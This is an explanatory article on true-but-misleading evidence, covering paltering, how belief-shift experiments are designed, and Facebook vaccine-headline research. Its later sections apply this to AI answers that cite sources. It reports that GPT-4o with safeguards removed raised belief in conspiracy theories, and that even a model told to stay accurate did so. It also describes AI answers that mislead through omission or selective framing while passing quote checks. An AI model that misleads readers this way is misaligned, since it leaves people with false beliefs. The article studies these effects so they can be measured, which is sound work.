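# True but Misleading Evidence: Measuring How Far It Shifts Beliefs, and What That Means for Judging AI Answers

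## What is true-but-misleading evidence, and how do experiments measure its effect on belief?

True-but-misleading evidence consists of accurate statements or quotations that lead a typical reader to a false conclusion because of how the writer selected or framed the facts, or what context the writer left out. Researchers in psychology, political science and communication study it with experiments that show people a message and measure how far their beliefs move. The subject now matters for artificial intelligence too, because many AI systems answer questions with quotations and links, and a reader can confirm that a quotation is genuine without finding out what the answer omitted.

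In September 2020, before the US presidential election, a temporary worker at the elections office of Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, threw military absentee ballots in the trash. Investigators recovered nine. Seven were out of their envelopes and showed votes for Donald Trump; the other two were in sealed envelopes, so nobody knew whom they favoured. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the computational social scientist Jennifer Allen says that a story about these ballots was the most popular one on Facebook in the run-up to the election, and that its headline did not mention the total of nine. The Citizens' Voice headline *Federal probe focuses on discarded Trump ballots in Luzerne County* (2020) also omits the number, which appears only in the body of the article.

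Nothing in that headline is false, but a reader who scrolls past it could easily conclude, wrongly, that somebody in Pennsylvania was destroying Trump votes on purpose and in numbers that mattered. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, in *A Report of Investigation Into the Department's Release of Public Statements* (2024), found that the worker was mentally impaired and appeared to have discarded the ballots by mistake. DOJ leaders already knew this early in the investigation, when David Freed, the US attorney for the district, made the case public. The inspectors wrote that the "selective details" Freed released suggested an intentional act and a likely crime.

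Whether a statement is true is therefore a separate question from whether the belief a reader takes from it is true. Freed first announced, incorrectly, that all nine ballots were votes for Trump, and Freed's office corrected the figures later that day. The correction did little for a reader who had concluded that somebody was stealing votes, because it still left out the facts about the worker and the mistake.

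### Falsehoods, selective facts, framing and paltering

An outright falsehood is a statement that is itself untrue, whatever it implies. The ballots story soon led to some. Trump told a campaign audience that "thousands of ballots" had ended up in dumpsters, as Walker (2024) recounts in *How 9 mistakenly discarded ballots in Luzerne County, Pa., fueled Trump's 2020 …*. A Facebook post claimed the thousands of ballots were in Wisconsin, and Samantha Putterman of the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated it False. Such claims are relatively easy to deal with because a fact-checker can look for the ballots and count them.

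Selective facts are facts that someone has chosen because they favour one side, leaving out the facts against it. A campaign speaker uses selective facts by citing the Luzerne ballots as evidence of fraud without saying how many there were or why they were in the trash. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, treat selective facts separately from exaggerations and fabrications. Saying there were thousands of ballots when there were nine exaggerates a real event, but the statement is still outright false.

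Misleading framing comes from how something is described. "Discarded Trump ballots" and "nine ballots thrown away in error" refer to the same ballots, but a reader will draw different conclusions from each. The inspectors objected to something similar in Freed's announcement, which named the presidential candidate on the ballots, against long-standing department practice, and did not mention the votes for other offices on the same ballots.

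Paltering is the intentional use of true-but-misleading evidence. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In the paper's example, a business owner's sales have grown for ten years, but the owner expects them to be flat next year. If a negotiating partner asks about next year, "I expect sales to grow" would be a lie, while "Over the last 10 years our sales have grown consistently" would be a palter. If the partner instead remarks that sales will surely keep rising, the owner can mislead by staying silent, which the researchers call lying by omission.

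People seem more comfortable paltering than lying. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, and 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they lied outright that often. In a separate experiment, online participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Some could choose between the truth and a lie, others between the truth and a palter about how smoothly the car drove. The palter was chosen by 71% of those offered it and the lie by 55%, even though the lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and the palter only 60%. The experiment involved tiny sums and the survey relied on self-reports, but their results agree, which gives some reason to expect misleading truths wherever people feel uneasy about stating falsehoods.

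True-but-misleading evidence is the wider term because it doesn't require an intent to mislead. If an editor drops the number nine for lack of space, the effect on the reader is the same as if the editor had meant to mislead.

### How a belief-shift experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know what the ballots headline does to its readers. They first choose a belief to measure, for instance that election workers in Pennsylvania were destroying Trump votes on purpose, and a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They recruit 1,000 people, and a computer assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. One group reads the headline. The other, the comparison group, reads a headline about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the question. If the first group averages 38 and the second 30, the estimated belief shift is the difference:

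belief shift = 38 − 30 = 8 points

Random assignment matters most. In ordinary life, people who click on a story about discarded votes may well already suspect theft, so comparing readers with non-readers would mix the story's effect with differences that existed before anyone read it. Random assignment spreads those differences about evenly over two large groups. The comparison group also accounts for anything else that affects the answers, such as that week's news. The experiment measures only an average effect and can't show how the headline affected any one person, because nobody has both read it and not read it.

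Some researchers measure stated intentions instead of beliefs. In the Facebook vaccine study, which Walsh describes in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, researchers showed participants vaccine headlines and tested how each one affected their intention to get vaccinated. Intentions are closer to behaviour than beliefs are, but they are still self-reported. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions.

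Researchers report results in a few standard forms. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 55% to 43% is 12 percentage points, or 22 percent of the starting value. A standardised effect is the shift divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. It lets readers compare studies that used different scales. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true average effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study.

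The most common experimental design in political science measures the outcome only once, after the message. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston point out in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that this design needs many participants. This is because people's answers differ from one another far more than a headline is likely to change them. If answers in the imaginary ballots experiment have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 8-point estimate has a confidence interval of about 4.3 to 11.7, even with 500 people in each group.

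If researchers also ask the question beforehand, they can adjust for each person's starting point. When the earlier and later answers correlate at ρ, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by roughly 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36. The interval narrows to about 5.8 to 10.2, and 180 people per group would give the same precision as 500 without the adjustment.

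Researchers long avoided the before-and-after design because they feared it would change the result. Someone who has just written "30" may want to look consistent and write "30" again. Clifford and colleagues compared it with other designs in six studies and reported little or no bias in the preprint *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a later, larger test covering six classic experiments with 13,163 participants, found that repeating the question consistently shrank the estimated effects, though by a small amount on average. A before-and-after experiment is therefore more likely to understate a belief shift than to inflate it.

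*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used this design with AI conversations in place of headlines. In its first study, each of 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, and rated their belief again. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it (10.1 to 14.1).

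The standardised effects were 1.19 and 1.06, which are very large for survey research, partly because the sample included only people who started out unsure. Their first ratings therefore had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. In a sample with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same 13.6-point rise would give a standardised effect of about 0.45. Costello and colleagues also had no control group without a persuasive conversation. They relied on earlier experiments in which people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs.

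Groups with similar average shifts can differ in how many people shift a lot. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

### Being moved and being misled

The two groups in that study shifted their beliefs by nearly the same amount, and chance could easily have produced the 1.5-point gap between them. Good evidence also shifts beliefs, as it should, so nobody could tell from the size of the shifts alone which group the AI had misled.

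To call a shift in belief an error, researchers need to know which belief the full body of evidence supports. Experts usually set this reference belief. Costello and colleagues instead had an AI fact-checker with web access assess each participant's theory, and it rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. Given those ratings, the upward shift in belief counts mostly as misleading and the downward shift mostly as correction.

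The distinction fits in one line. Let r be the reference belief, b₀ a reader's belief without the message and b₁ the belief with it. The message moves the reader by b₁ − b₀, and it misleads the reader if the distance to the reference grows:

|b₁ − r| > |b₀ − r|

A shift in the right direction can still mislead by going too far. For example, experts might put the risk of a vaccine side effect at 10 on some scale. A reader who moves from 2 to 40 after a true news report has correctly learned that the risk exists, but their estimate is now 30 points off instead of 8.

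Whether a headline counts as misleading also depends on which question researchers ask. If they ask whether election workers were destroying Trump votes on purpose, the reference belief is close to 0, so any rise that the ballots headline causes is error. If they ask whether a Pennsylvania elections office had thrown away ballots marked for Trump, the reference belief is 100, so the same headline informs its readers. A researcher who asked only the second question would conclude that the headline isn't misleading.

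Intentions raise a further difficulty, because an intention cannot be true or false. Someone can decide against a vaccine without believing anything untrue, so researchers need a separate argument, or a separate question about beliefs, to show that the decision rests on a mistake. According to Walsh, David Rand, who co-wrote the Facebook vaccine study, wants headline writers to consider belief by asking whether a headline is likely to cause inaccurate perceptions.

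A fair reference belief also has to specify whose evidence it draws on and when. The Inspector General's account appeared in 2024, so no newspaper editor could have consulted it in September 2020. But Freed's announcement included the number nine, so a headline writer could have used it that day. Only people inside the government knew about the worker's condition. Walker reports that the FBI had interviewed the worker two days before the announcement.

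One of the later experiments by Costello and colleagues comes closer to testing true-but-misleading evidence. They told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell to 5.9%, and belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6). The remaining false claims may account for some of that rise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of true statements. But most of what these participants read was accurate, and it increased their belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false.

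### One view and many views

A belief-shift experiment estimates a per-view effect, the average shift that one exposure to an item causes. Total impact combines this with the size of the audience. In the simplest case:

total impact = per-view effect × number of views

A post's total effect on belief can be estimated by multiplying the average shift per view by the number of views. A false post that shifts belief by 2 points and reaches 1,000 people would have a total effect of 2,000 points, while a true but lopsided article that shifts belief by half a point and reaches a million people would have a total effect of 500,000. In the Facebook vaccine study, according to Penn Engineering, false posts were more persuasive per view, but accurate vaccine-skeptical stories had the larger total effect because far more people saw them. This calculation assumes that people respond to a post in their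 feed as they do in a survey, and that a fifth viewing shifts belief as much as the first, though neither assumption is certain.

### Cited answers, raters and quote checks

A cited answer is an AI answer that quotes or links to sources. A rater is a person who judges such answers, and developers use raters' judgments to train or evaluate their models. A quote check tests whether a quotation appears in its source and supports the sentence it is attached to.

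An AI system could answer a question about election fraud by reporting that federal investigators had found discarded military ballots and quoting Freed's corrected sentence about the seven Trump votes. The answer would pass a quote check, but a reader might come away believing in a plot because it leaves out that the ballots were discarded by mistake. A completed answer is the same answer with the omitted context restored. The omission effect is the difference in belief between people who read the original answer and people who read the completed one.

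Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, sort misleading AI outputs along similar lines. Fabrication produces false content, omission withholds relevant truths, and what they call pragmatic distortion misleads with technically true statements, through framing or selective emphasis. Real citations used out of context belong in the last group. They define deception only by whether outputs systematically produce false beliefs, so they don't need to settle whether a model can intend anything.

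Shi and colleagues then examined 50 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on models. All 50 test for fabrication and nine test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none focuses on it. Shi and colleagues attribute this neglect to the difficulty of testing for omission and distortion. To test for omission, someone must first specify what the answer should have contained, and to test for distortion, someone must judge what readers would infer. Researchers who run a belief-shift experiment can measure what readers infer by asking them, instead of relying on someone's judgment.

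## Did accurate vaccine-skeptical headlines do more harm than false ones?

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) tested whether false posts on social media explain the low uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, as many people have claimed. It estimated how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million US Facebook users. Skeptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered those intentions about 46 times as much in total as posts flagged as misinformation, although the flagged posts did more harm per view.

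It is harder to say whether those skeptical stories were accurate, and whether they kept anyone from getting vaccinated.

### Two experiments on 130 headlines

Allen and colleagues measured persuasion with two survey experiments and took the viewing figures from Facebook.

The first experiment tested false claims on 8,603 Americans recruited through Lucid, an online survey platform. Participants said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked, and then answered the questions again. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, seeing one false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The drop didn't differ significantly by age, gender, party, vaccination status or prior willingness, but it varied a lot between items,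 and an item's being false was not enough to lower intentions.

The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 Americans and 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely, bringing the totals to 130 headlines and 18,725 participants. On average, at most about 112 people saw each of the 90 headlines, so the estimate for any single headline is rough. Because the pattern across headlines is more informative, the researchers looked for features that the damaging ones had in common.

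A separate group of people rated how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which political party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine harmed or helped a person's health. The researchers then ran a random-effects meta-regression, which treats each headline as a separate small experiment and tests which features go with larger effects. Only implied harm to health consistently predicted how much a headline lowered intentions to get vaccinated. Whether the headline came from a mainstream outlet or a low-quality one made no significant difference.

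False headlines had more negative effects than true ones. But in an analysis that included both falsity and implied harm, only implied harm significantly predicted the effect. This suggests that false headlines were stronger mainly because they made the vaccine sound more dangerous. An invented story can describe more harm than actually occurred. With only 130 headlines, the analysis can't rule out a small additional effect of falsity, but it gives no reason to expect true headlines to be harmless.

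### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

Social Science One, a large dataset that Facebook had released to academics, records how many users viewed each link. Allen and colleagues took from it every link about the COVID-19 vaccine that came out in the first three months of 2021 and users had shared publicly more than 100 times. They had tested 130 headlines, about 1% of the number of links, so they had to predict the effect of the rest.

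MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method as a combination of the "wisdom of crowds" and language-processing tools. The method estimates how ratings relate to measured effects in tested headlines, then uses that relationship to predict the effects of untested ones. For example, if each point on a 0-to-10 scale of implied harm were associated with a further drop of 0.2 percentage points in vaccination intentions, an untested headline rated 6 would have a predicted effect of −1.2 points. The real model is more elaborate, but it also saves effort because rating a headline takes far fewer people than measuring its effect. The same approach might reduce the effort needed to audit AI answers.

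These predictions will be wrong for many individual headlines. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of links, but errors remain if the model consistently overrates or underrates a certain type of story. Errors matter most for the few links that drew enormous audiences.

### Multiplying persuasion by views

The researchers multiplied each link's predicted effect by its views, added up the results and divided by the number of users:

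average impact per user = Σ (views of a link × predicted effect of that link) ÷ number of users

The flagged links had 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views that all the vaccine links received. Divided among 233 million users, that is about 0.037 views each, or one view for every 27 people. The first experiment's average of −1.5 points per view allows a quick check of the total:

0.037 × (−1.5) ≈ −0.056 points per user

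The researchers estimated the effect of flagged content at −0.05 points, using a separate prediction for every link. For unflagged vaccine-skeptical content, the estimate was −2.28 points, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease research centre. The figure of 46 comes from dividing 2.28 by 0.05, which gives 45.6.

That ratio also gives an idea of how many views the skeptical stories had. If they had been as persuasive per view as the flagged ones, they would have needed 46 times as many views, or about 400 million, to have 46 times the impact. Rand told MIT Sloan that this "gray-area content" was less harmful per exposure, so it must have had even more views than that.

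The ranking per view comes partly from the model. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) quotes the researchers as writing that flagged links were more likely to reduce vaccination intentions "as predicted by our model". The researchers were comparing flagged links with unflagged vaccine links in general, including stories favourable to the vaccine. Still, the ranking fits the experimental findings on false headlines, and Allen and Rand have both repeated it for the skeptical stories specifically.

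The most-viewed link, a Chicago Tribune story, shows how much audience size matters. Gregory Michael, a doctor in Florida, received a Pfizer shot at the end of 2020 and died suddenly on 3 January 2021. The Tribune republished the South Florida Sun Sentinel's report of his death under a headline that began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating. Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), a feature on misinformation research, notes that the article itself made clear that the authorities hadn't established a link to the vaccine.

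Most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts, which found that users had shared 75% of news links without opening them. Since even people who share a story often haven't read it, those who scroll past it probably haven't either. This is a good reason to test headlines on their own, as Allen and colleagues did.

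The Tribune story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. To match their combined impact of −0.05 points per user, it needed to lower intentions by only about 0.2 points per view:

0.05 × 233 million ÷ 54.9 million ≈ 0.21

That is a seventh of the average effect of the debunked items in the first experiment. So a single true story could plausibly have outweighed all the flagged falsehoods, even if it was much less persuasive than a typical one.

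Facebook's fact-checking may still have reduced the harm from false posts. Facebook limited the spread of posts that fact-checkers had flagged, and the researchers attribute the small audience for flagged links to a mix of that policy and a lack of interest to begin with. The −0.05 points are therefore the damage that remained after moderation. The study doesn't estimate how much damage the same falsehoods would have done without moderation.

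### Unflagged stories and accurate ones

The study compares stories that fact-checkers flagged with stories they didn't flag, which is different from comparing false stories with accurate ones. Some of the unflagged stories may have been false, because fact-checkers can't examine everything. The flagged group isn't purely false either, because it includes links marked as out of context or as a mixture of true and false.

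Descriptions of the study often blur the difference between unflagged, accurate and misleading stories. Allen (2024) calls the skeptical stories "factually accurate" in *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, the thesis on which the paper draws. The American Association for the Advancement of Science calls them "unflagged misinformation" in its press release *Studied on social media*. In *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention*, a commentary that Science published with the paper, van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2024) describe them as expressing misleading views. A story can be both accurate and misleading, but the absence of a flag doesn't show that it is either.

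It's possible to get a rough idea of how much this could matter. Websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, or about 138 million, which is 16 times as many as the flagged links. Suppose that every one of those views was of a falsehood as damaging as the debunked items in the first experiment. Those falsehoods would then have lowered intentions by about 0.9 points per user:

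138 million ÷ 233 million × 1.5 ≈ 0.89

This would leave about 1.4 of the combined 2.3 points for stories from more credible outlets. If those stories were accurate, they would still have done more damage than the false ones, but about 1.6 times as much instead of 46. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since low-credibility sites also publish true stories and stories that have nothing to do with harm. VaccineNation's account also attributes almost all of the effect to mainstream sites. The conclusion that accurate stories did more damage therefore looks fairly safe, but the figure of 46 depends heavily on which stories fact-checkers happened to flag. To compare accurate and false content directly, researchers would have to sort items by accuracy themselves and show both kinds equally often, as Allen, Tohidi and colleagues did in their 2025 experiment on selective facts.

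A second difficulty is that the researchers measured intentions to get vaccinated, which can fall without anyone being misled. The study therefore can't show how many readers of the Tribune headline concluded, without proof, that the vaccine had killed the doctor.

Researchers disagree even about whether the Tribune story is misinformation. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement uses it as a leading example because of how the headline framed the death. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told the reporter of the Pulitzer Center feature that calling the story misinformation isn't useful, and objected to putting everything under that term. In a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, more than half agreed or tended to agree that clickbait headlines of this kind count as misinformation.

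In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand suggest a way to settle such cases. They want academics to formalise what counts as misleading, for example by running experiments that measure a story's effect on relevant beliefs. For the Tribune headline, that would mean asking readers how likely it is that the vaccine caused the death. The Facebook study didn't measure such beliefs, so it is better evidence about which stories discouraged vaccination than about which ones misled people.

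### Three million vaccinations

The most widely repeated result is that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen the skeptical stories. A 2.3-point drop in vaccination intentions among 233 million users corresponds to about 5.4 million people. The researchers reduced this to 3 million using existing data on how vaccination intentions translate into behaviour, which implies that a little over half of the lost intentions would have become vaccinations. Allen told Penn Engineering that the result was a "back-of-the-envelope estimate".

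AAAS writes that the researchers estimated the links' effect on vaccination uptake, and *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, reports the 2.28 points as a fall in vaccination rates, but the researchers never observed whether anyone in their experiments got vaccinated. The Pulitzer Center feature cites a review of 759 misinformation studies, of which fewer than 1% looked at what participants later did. It also quotes the political scientist Thomas Wood, whose experiments found that correcting people's false beliefs generally didn't change whether they got vaccinated or how they voted.

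A brief change in intention after reading one headline may not predict behaviour as well as ordinary differences in intention between people do. Someone who has firmly decided against vaccination is likely to act on that decision, whereas someone who just moved from 70 to 68 on a scale may have moved back by the time an appointment becomes available. Data on how well stated intentions predict behaviour mostly reflect ordinary differences between people, so estimates based on them may overstate how many vaccinations the headlines prevented.

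Adding up the effects of many views raises a similar problem. The experiments measured the effect of a single item, but the average user saw between 11 and 12 vaccine links in three months. In the sum, each view counts at its full effect, and that effect lasts. Suppose one headline about a death after vaccination lowers intentions by 1 point and each further headline has half the effect of the one before. Four headlines would then lower intentions by about 1.9 points instead of 4.

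Diminishing effects of this kind would probably shrink the total for skeptical stories more than the total for flagged ones, because users saw several skeptical stories but less than one flagged story on average. The difference may be smaller than these averages suggest, since a small minority of users see most of the outright fake news and may see a lot of it. Even so, the calculation for the Tribune headline hardly depends on repeated views. CIDRAP reports that more than 50 million different users saw it, so one small effect on each would be enough to match the total effect of the flagged links.

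The total leaves out videos, photos and text that users posted directly on Facebook, as well as links with 100 or fewer public shares, so in this respect it is too low. The researchers therefore call their estimate a lower bound. But it would be a lower bound only if the effects of separate views added up and lasted, and the missing posts aren't evidence either way.

### Experiments that found no effect

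The calculation depends on the small effect of seeing a headline once, and another research group looked for that effect and didn't find it. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments from June and July 2021 in which people who hadn't yet had a COVID-19 vaccine saw vaccine headlines. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

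Their first experiment had 1,269 participants from six mostly English-speaking countries. One group saw a made-up anti-vaccine headline, such as a report that a Pfizer whistleblower had been in a fatal crash. Another saw a made-up pro-vaccine headline, and a third saw only neutral news. Everyone then rated several intentions, including getting a COVID-19 vaccine, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were 4.99 after the anti-vaccine headlines, 5.01 after the pro-vaccine ones and 4.96 after neutral news.

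The second experiment is more relevant to true-but-misleading evidence because it used accurate headlines. The researchers showed 646 new people true headlines for or against the vaccine, including one about a doubling in the rate of rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine. The true anti-vaccine headlines had no significant effect on intentions either. This result is weaker evidence than the first experiment's because the researchers compared the new participants with the earlier neutral group instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time.

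In the third experiment, with 1,548 people, some participants saw the same made-up headline twice, a few days apart. Repetition raised the average accuracy rating of the anti-vaccine headlines from 2.18 to 2.56 out of 5, but it still didn't lower participants' average intention to get vaccinated.

Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict with the Facebook study. The researchers designed their first experiment to detect a difference of roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. A fall of 1.5 percentage points, converted proportionally to that scale, is only 0.09 of a point. With about 420 people in each group, the difference between the anti-vaccine and neutral groups has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3 points. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions reduces that to just under 0.2, which is still twice the effect. By the same arithmetic, the researchers would have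 needed about 3,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

de Saint Laurent and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, a measure of how much better one hypothesis fits the data than another. In the first experiment it favoured no effect by about 33 to 1. But this kind of test usually compares no effect with effects of a size that psychologists would ordinarily look for. It can come out strongly in favour of no effect even when there is a real effect as small as 0.09 of a point.

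Sample size can't explain everything, however. In the third experiment, people who had seen the anti-vaccine falsehoods reported somewhat higher vaccination intentions than people who had seen neutral news (4.75 compared with 4.51, after adjustment for their earlier opinions). If false headlines usually lower intentions, a larger sample should have shown a fall. The researchers suggest that the claims may have backfired or reminded people of arguments they already knew in favour of the vaccine. They also warn that the effect may be unreliable, and here too a Bayes factor moderately favoured no effect.

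Timing may have played a part. By June 2021, most people had heard arguments about the vaccines for months, and those who were still unvaccinated may have made up their minds. de Saint Laurent and colleagues point to an experiment with 8,001 people in September 2020, before any of the vaccines were available, in which false headlines did lower vaccination intentions. A weakness of this argument is that the first Facebook experiment also found an effect, even though it must have taken place after the rollout began, since some participants were already vaccinated.

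The choice of headlines is a better explanation. Allen and colleagues used 40 false items from real life and found that their effects differed widely. de Saint Laurent and colleagues used five made-up anti-vaccine headlines and five true ones, and such a small selection could easily have a weaker average effect. They tried to prevent this by running a pilot and choosing the headlines that people thought most likely to influence vaccination. But people may be poor judges of that, and some of the true headlines included reassurance. The one about blood clots began by saying that the official advice was unlikely to change. The Tribune headline was about the death of a healthy person and included no such reassurance.

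The two sets of experiments suggest that one headline usually changes vaccination intentions very little. The Facebook study had larger samples and a wider range of real stories, so its estimate of 1.5 points for false items deserves more weight than the null results. But when an effect this small is multiplied by hundreds of millions of views, a small error in it can change the total a lot. If the true effect of a typical skeptical headline was half what the model predicted, the total would be halved too.

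### Reliable articles among people who share fake news

Allen and colleagues' calculation takes the number of views as given and doesn't examine who spread the skeptical stories. Goel, Green and colleagues partly address that question in a study of Twitter, now called X. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) looks at articles from reliable outlets that were popular with people who also shared fake news.

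The researchers matched more than 1.6 million US Twitter users to voter records and collected the news links these users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. They identified fake-news sites using ratings from NewsGuard, which assesses news outlets. For each article from a mainstream outlet, they calculated how likely the same users were to share both it and a fake-news article, allowing for how popular each was on its own. The top 1% formed the co-shared group, and articles from the same outlets outside the top 5% formed the comparison group.

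Software then broke each article into simple statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccines harm people". The researchers called a statement a potentially misleading narrative if it appeared repeatedly in fake news or in a claim that fact-checkers had rated false. The co-shared articles contained 0.94 of these narratives on average and the comparison articles 0.58. Some overlap is inevitable because fake news and real news cover the same subjects in similar words, so the difference matters more than either number. After the researchers adjusted for the political leanings of the audience, co-shared articles still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing such a narrative.

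That is a modest difference, and the examples do more to show how accurate articles can support a false story. One is a Washington Post headline, *Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths*. It was true, but it left out that most Americans had been vaccinated by then. Imagine a country where 80% of people are vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 70%. If everyone is otherwise at equal risk, vaccinated people will account for about 55% of deaths, even though the vaccine is working well:

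(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.55

Other articles became misleading when people shared them years later. In 2012 the New York Times ran a story headlined *As More Vote by Mail, Faulty Ballots Could Impact Elections*. In 2020, users who had shared fake news about voter fraud shared this story too, and some mentioned the newspaper's name to make their case more convincing. The editor could hardly have foreseen this, and a fact-checker would have found nothing false in the article.

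The software can't recognise this kind of misuse by itself. The researchers read nine co-shared articles from liberal outlets that contained narratives about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had headlines that were easy to misread, two were old stories in a new context, and four had no obvious misleading use. The software also works sentence by sentence, so it can pick up a false claim that an article goes on to refute, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods*.

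Goel and colleagues checked a random sample of tweets and found that people rarely shared articles to criticise them. According to Petrova, users who shared the co-shared mainstream articles had nearly twice as many followers on average as those who shared only fake news. This fits the Facebook result that accurate or unflagged stories reach more people, although follower counts are only a rough guide to how many people see a post. Goel and colleagues didn't measure beliefs, so we can't tell from their results how many of those followers formed a false belief.

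## Shown equally often, do selective facts shift beliefs as much as lies?

The posts that fact-checkers flagged in the Facebook study were less accurate than the other skeptical stories, but they were also more discouraging per view, and far fewer people saw them. To find out whether a lie persuades better than a selective truth, researchers have to use both to support the same conclusion and show them equally often.

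So far, the answer depends on the subject. In news articles, selective facts shifted opinions about as much as lies did. In conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI told to make only accurate claims raised belief a little over a third as much as one allowed to lie, partly because it sometimes didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for it, it was about two-thirds as persuasive. Some other experiments found truthful messages more persuasive than false ones, but they didn't test selective facts separately.

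### Articles slanted with facts and with lies

In their 2025 experiment, Allen and colleagues had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write articles that were either positive or negative about their subject. Each article got its slant from selective facts, exaggerations or fabrications. The selective facts came from mainstream news coverage, and the researchers randomly assigned readers to articles.

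With a design like this, the effect of slant can be worked out separately for each level of accuracy:

slant effect = average opinion after the positive article − average opinion after the negative article

Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 after reading an article about it. When the articles use selective facts, readers of the positive version average 58 and readers of the negative version average 46, so the slant effect is 12 points. When the articles are fabricated, the averages are 59 and 46, so the slant effect is 13 points. The persuasive advantage of lying is the difference between the two effects, 1 point.

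Allen and colleagues found that lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of selective facts. How large a difference this rules out depends on the margin of error. In the invented example, with a margin of 5 points either way, lies could still be up to 6 points, or 50%, stronger than selective facts. It is therefore safer to conclude that lies have no large advantage than that they have none.

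This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Facebook study, in which false headlines lowered vaccination intentions more than true ones. The false headlines seemed to have a larger effect mainly because they implied more harm. The newer experiment left less room for a difference in implied harm because its true and false articles took the same side of the same subject.

Tohidi, one of the researchers, describes a preregistered companion experiment with 2,141 participants, *Language Models Reveal the Persuasive Power of Biased News*, in which all the articles were accurate. Changing only the articles' tone and selection of facts shifted people's policy views and emotional responses on a range of topics. Negative articles had stronger effects than positive ones, and people who knew less about a topic shifted more.

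A careless method for writing these articles could make one side's article longer or better informed. *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024) describes the method used in a pilot about the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate rise of March 2023. GPT-4 labelled every sentence in the news coverage as a fact, an opinion or a quote, and as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers grouped sentences that meant the same thing and kept the most informative ones from each group. An AI model then wrote one article from 16 positive facts and another from 16 negative facts.

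The researchers varied framing separately from the choice of facts, by adding positive or negative quotes and opinions and asking for a matching tone. They left out articles that paired positive facts with negative framing, or negative facts with positive framing, because real news articles rarely do this. Reading a single slanted article changed how people saw the event.

Policy views and feelings have no correct value, so a shift in them doesn't show that anyone was misled. When the question is factual, though, two slanted articles can reveal an error even if nobody knows the right answer. Let b₊ be the average belief after the positive article, b₋ the average belief after the negative one and r the reference belief. Then, whatever r is:

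|b₊ − r| + |b₋ − r| ≥ |b₊ − b₋|

If readers of one accurate article put the chance of a recession at 40% and readers of the other put it at 60%, the two groups' errors add up to at least 20 points, so at least one group is wrong. To find out which one, and whether the article made that group's belief less accurate, researchers still need a reference belief and a comparison group.

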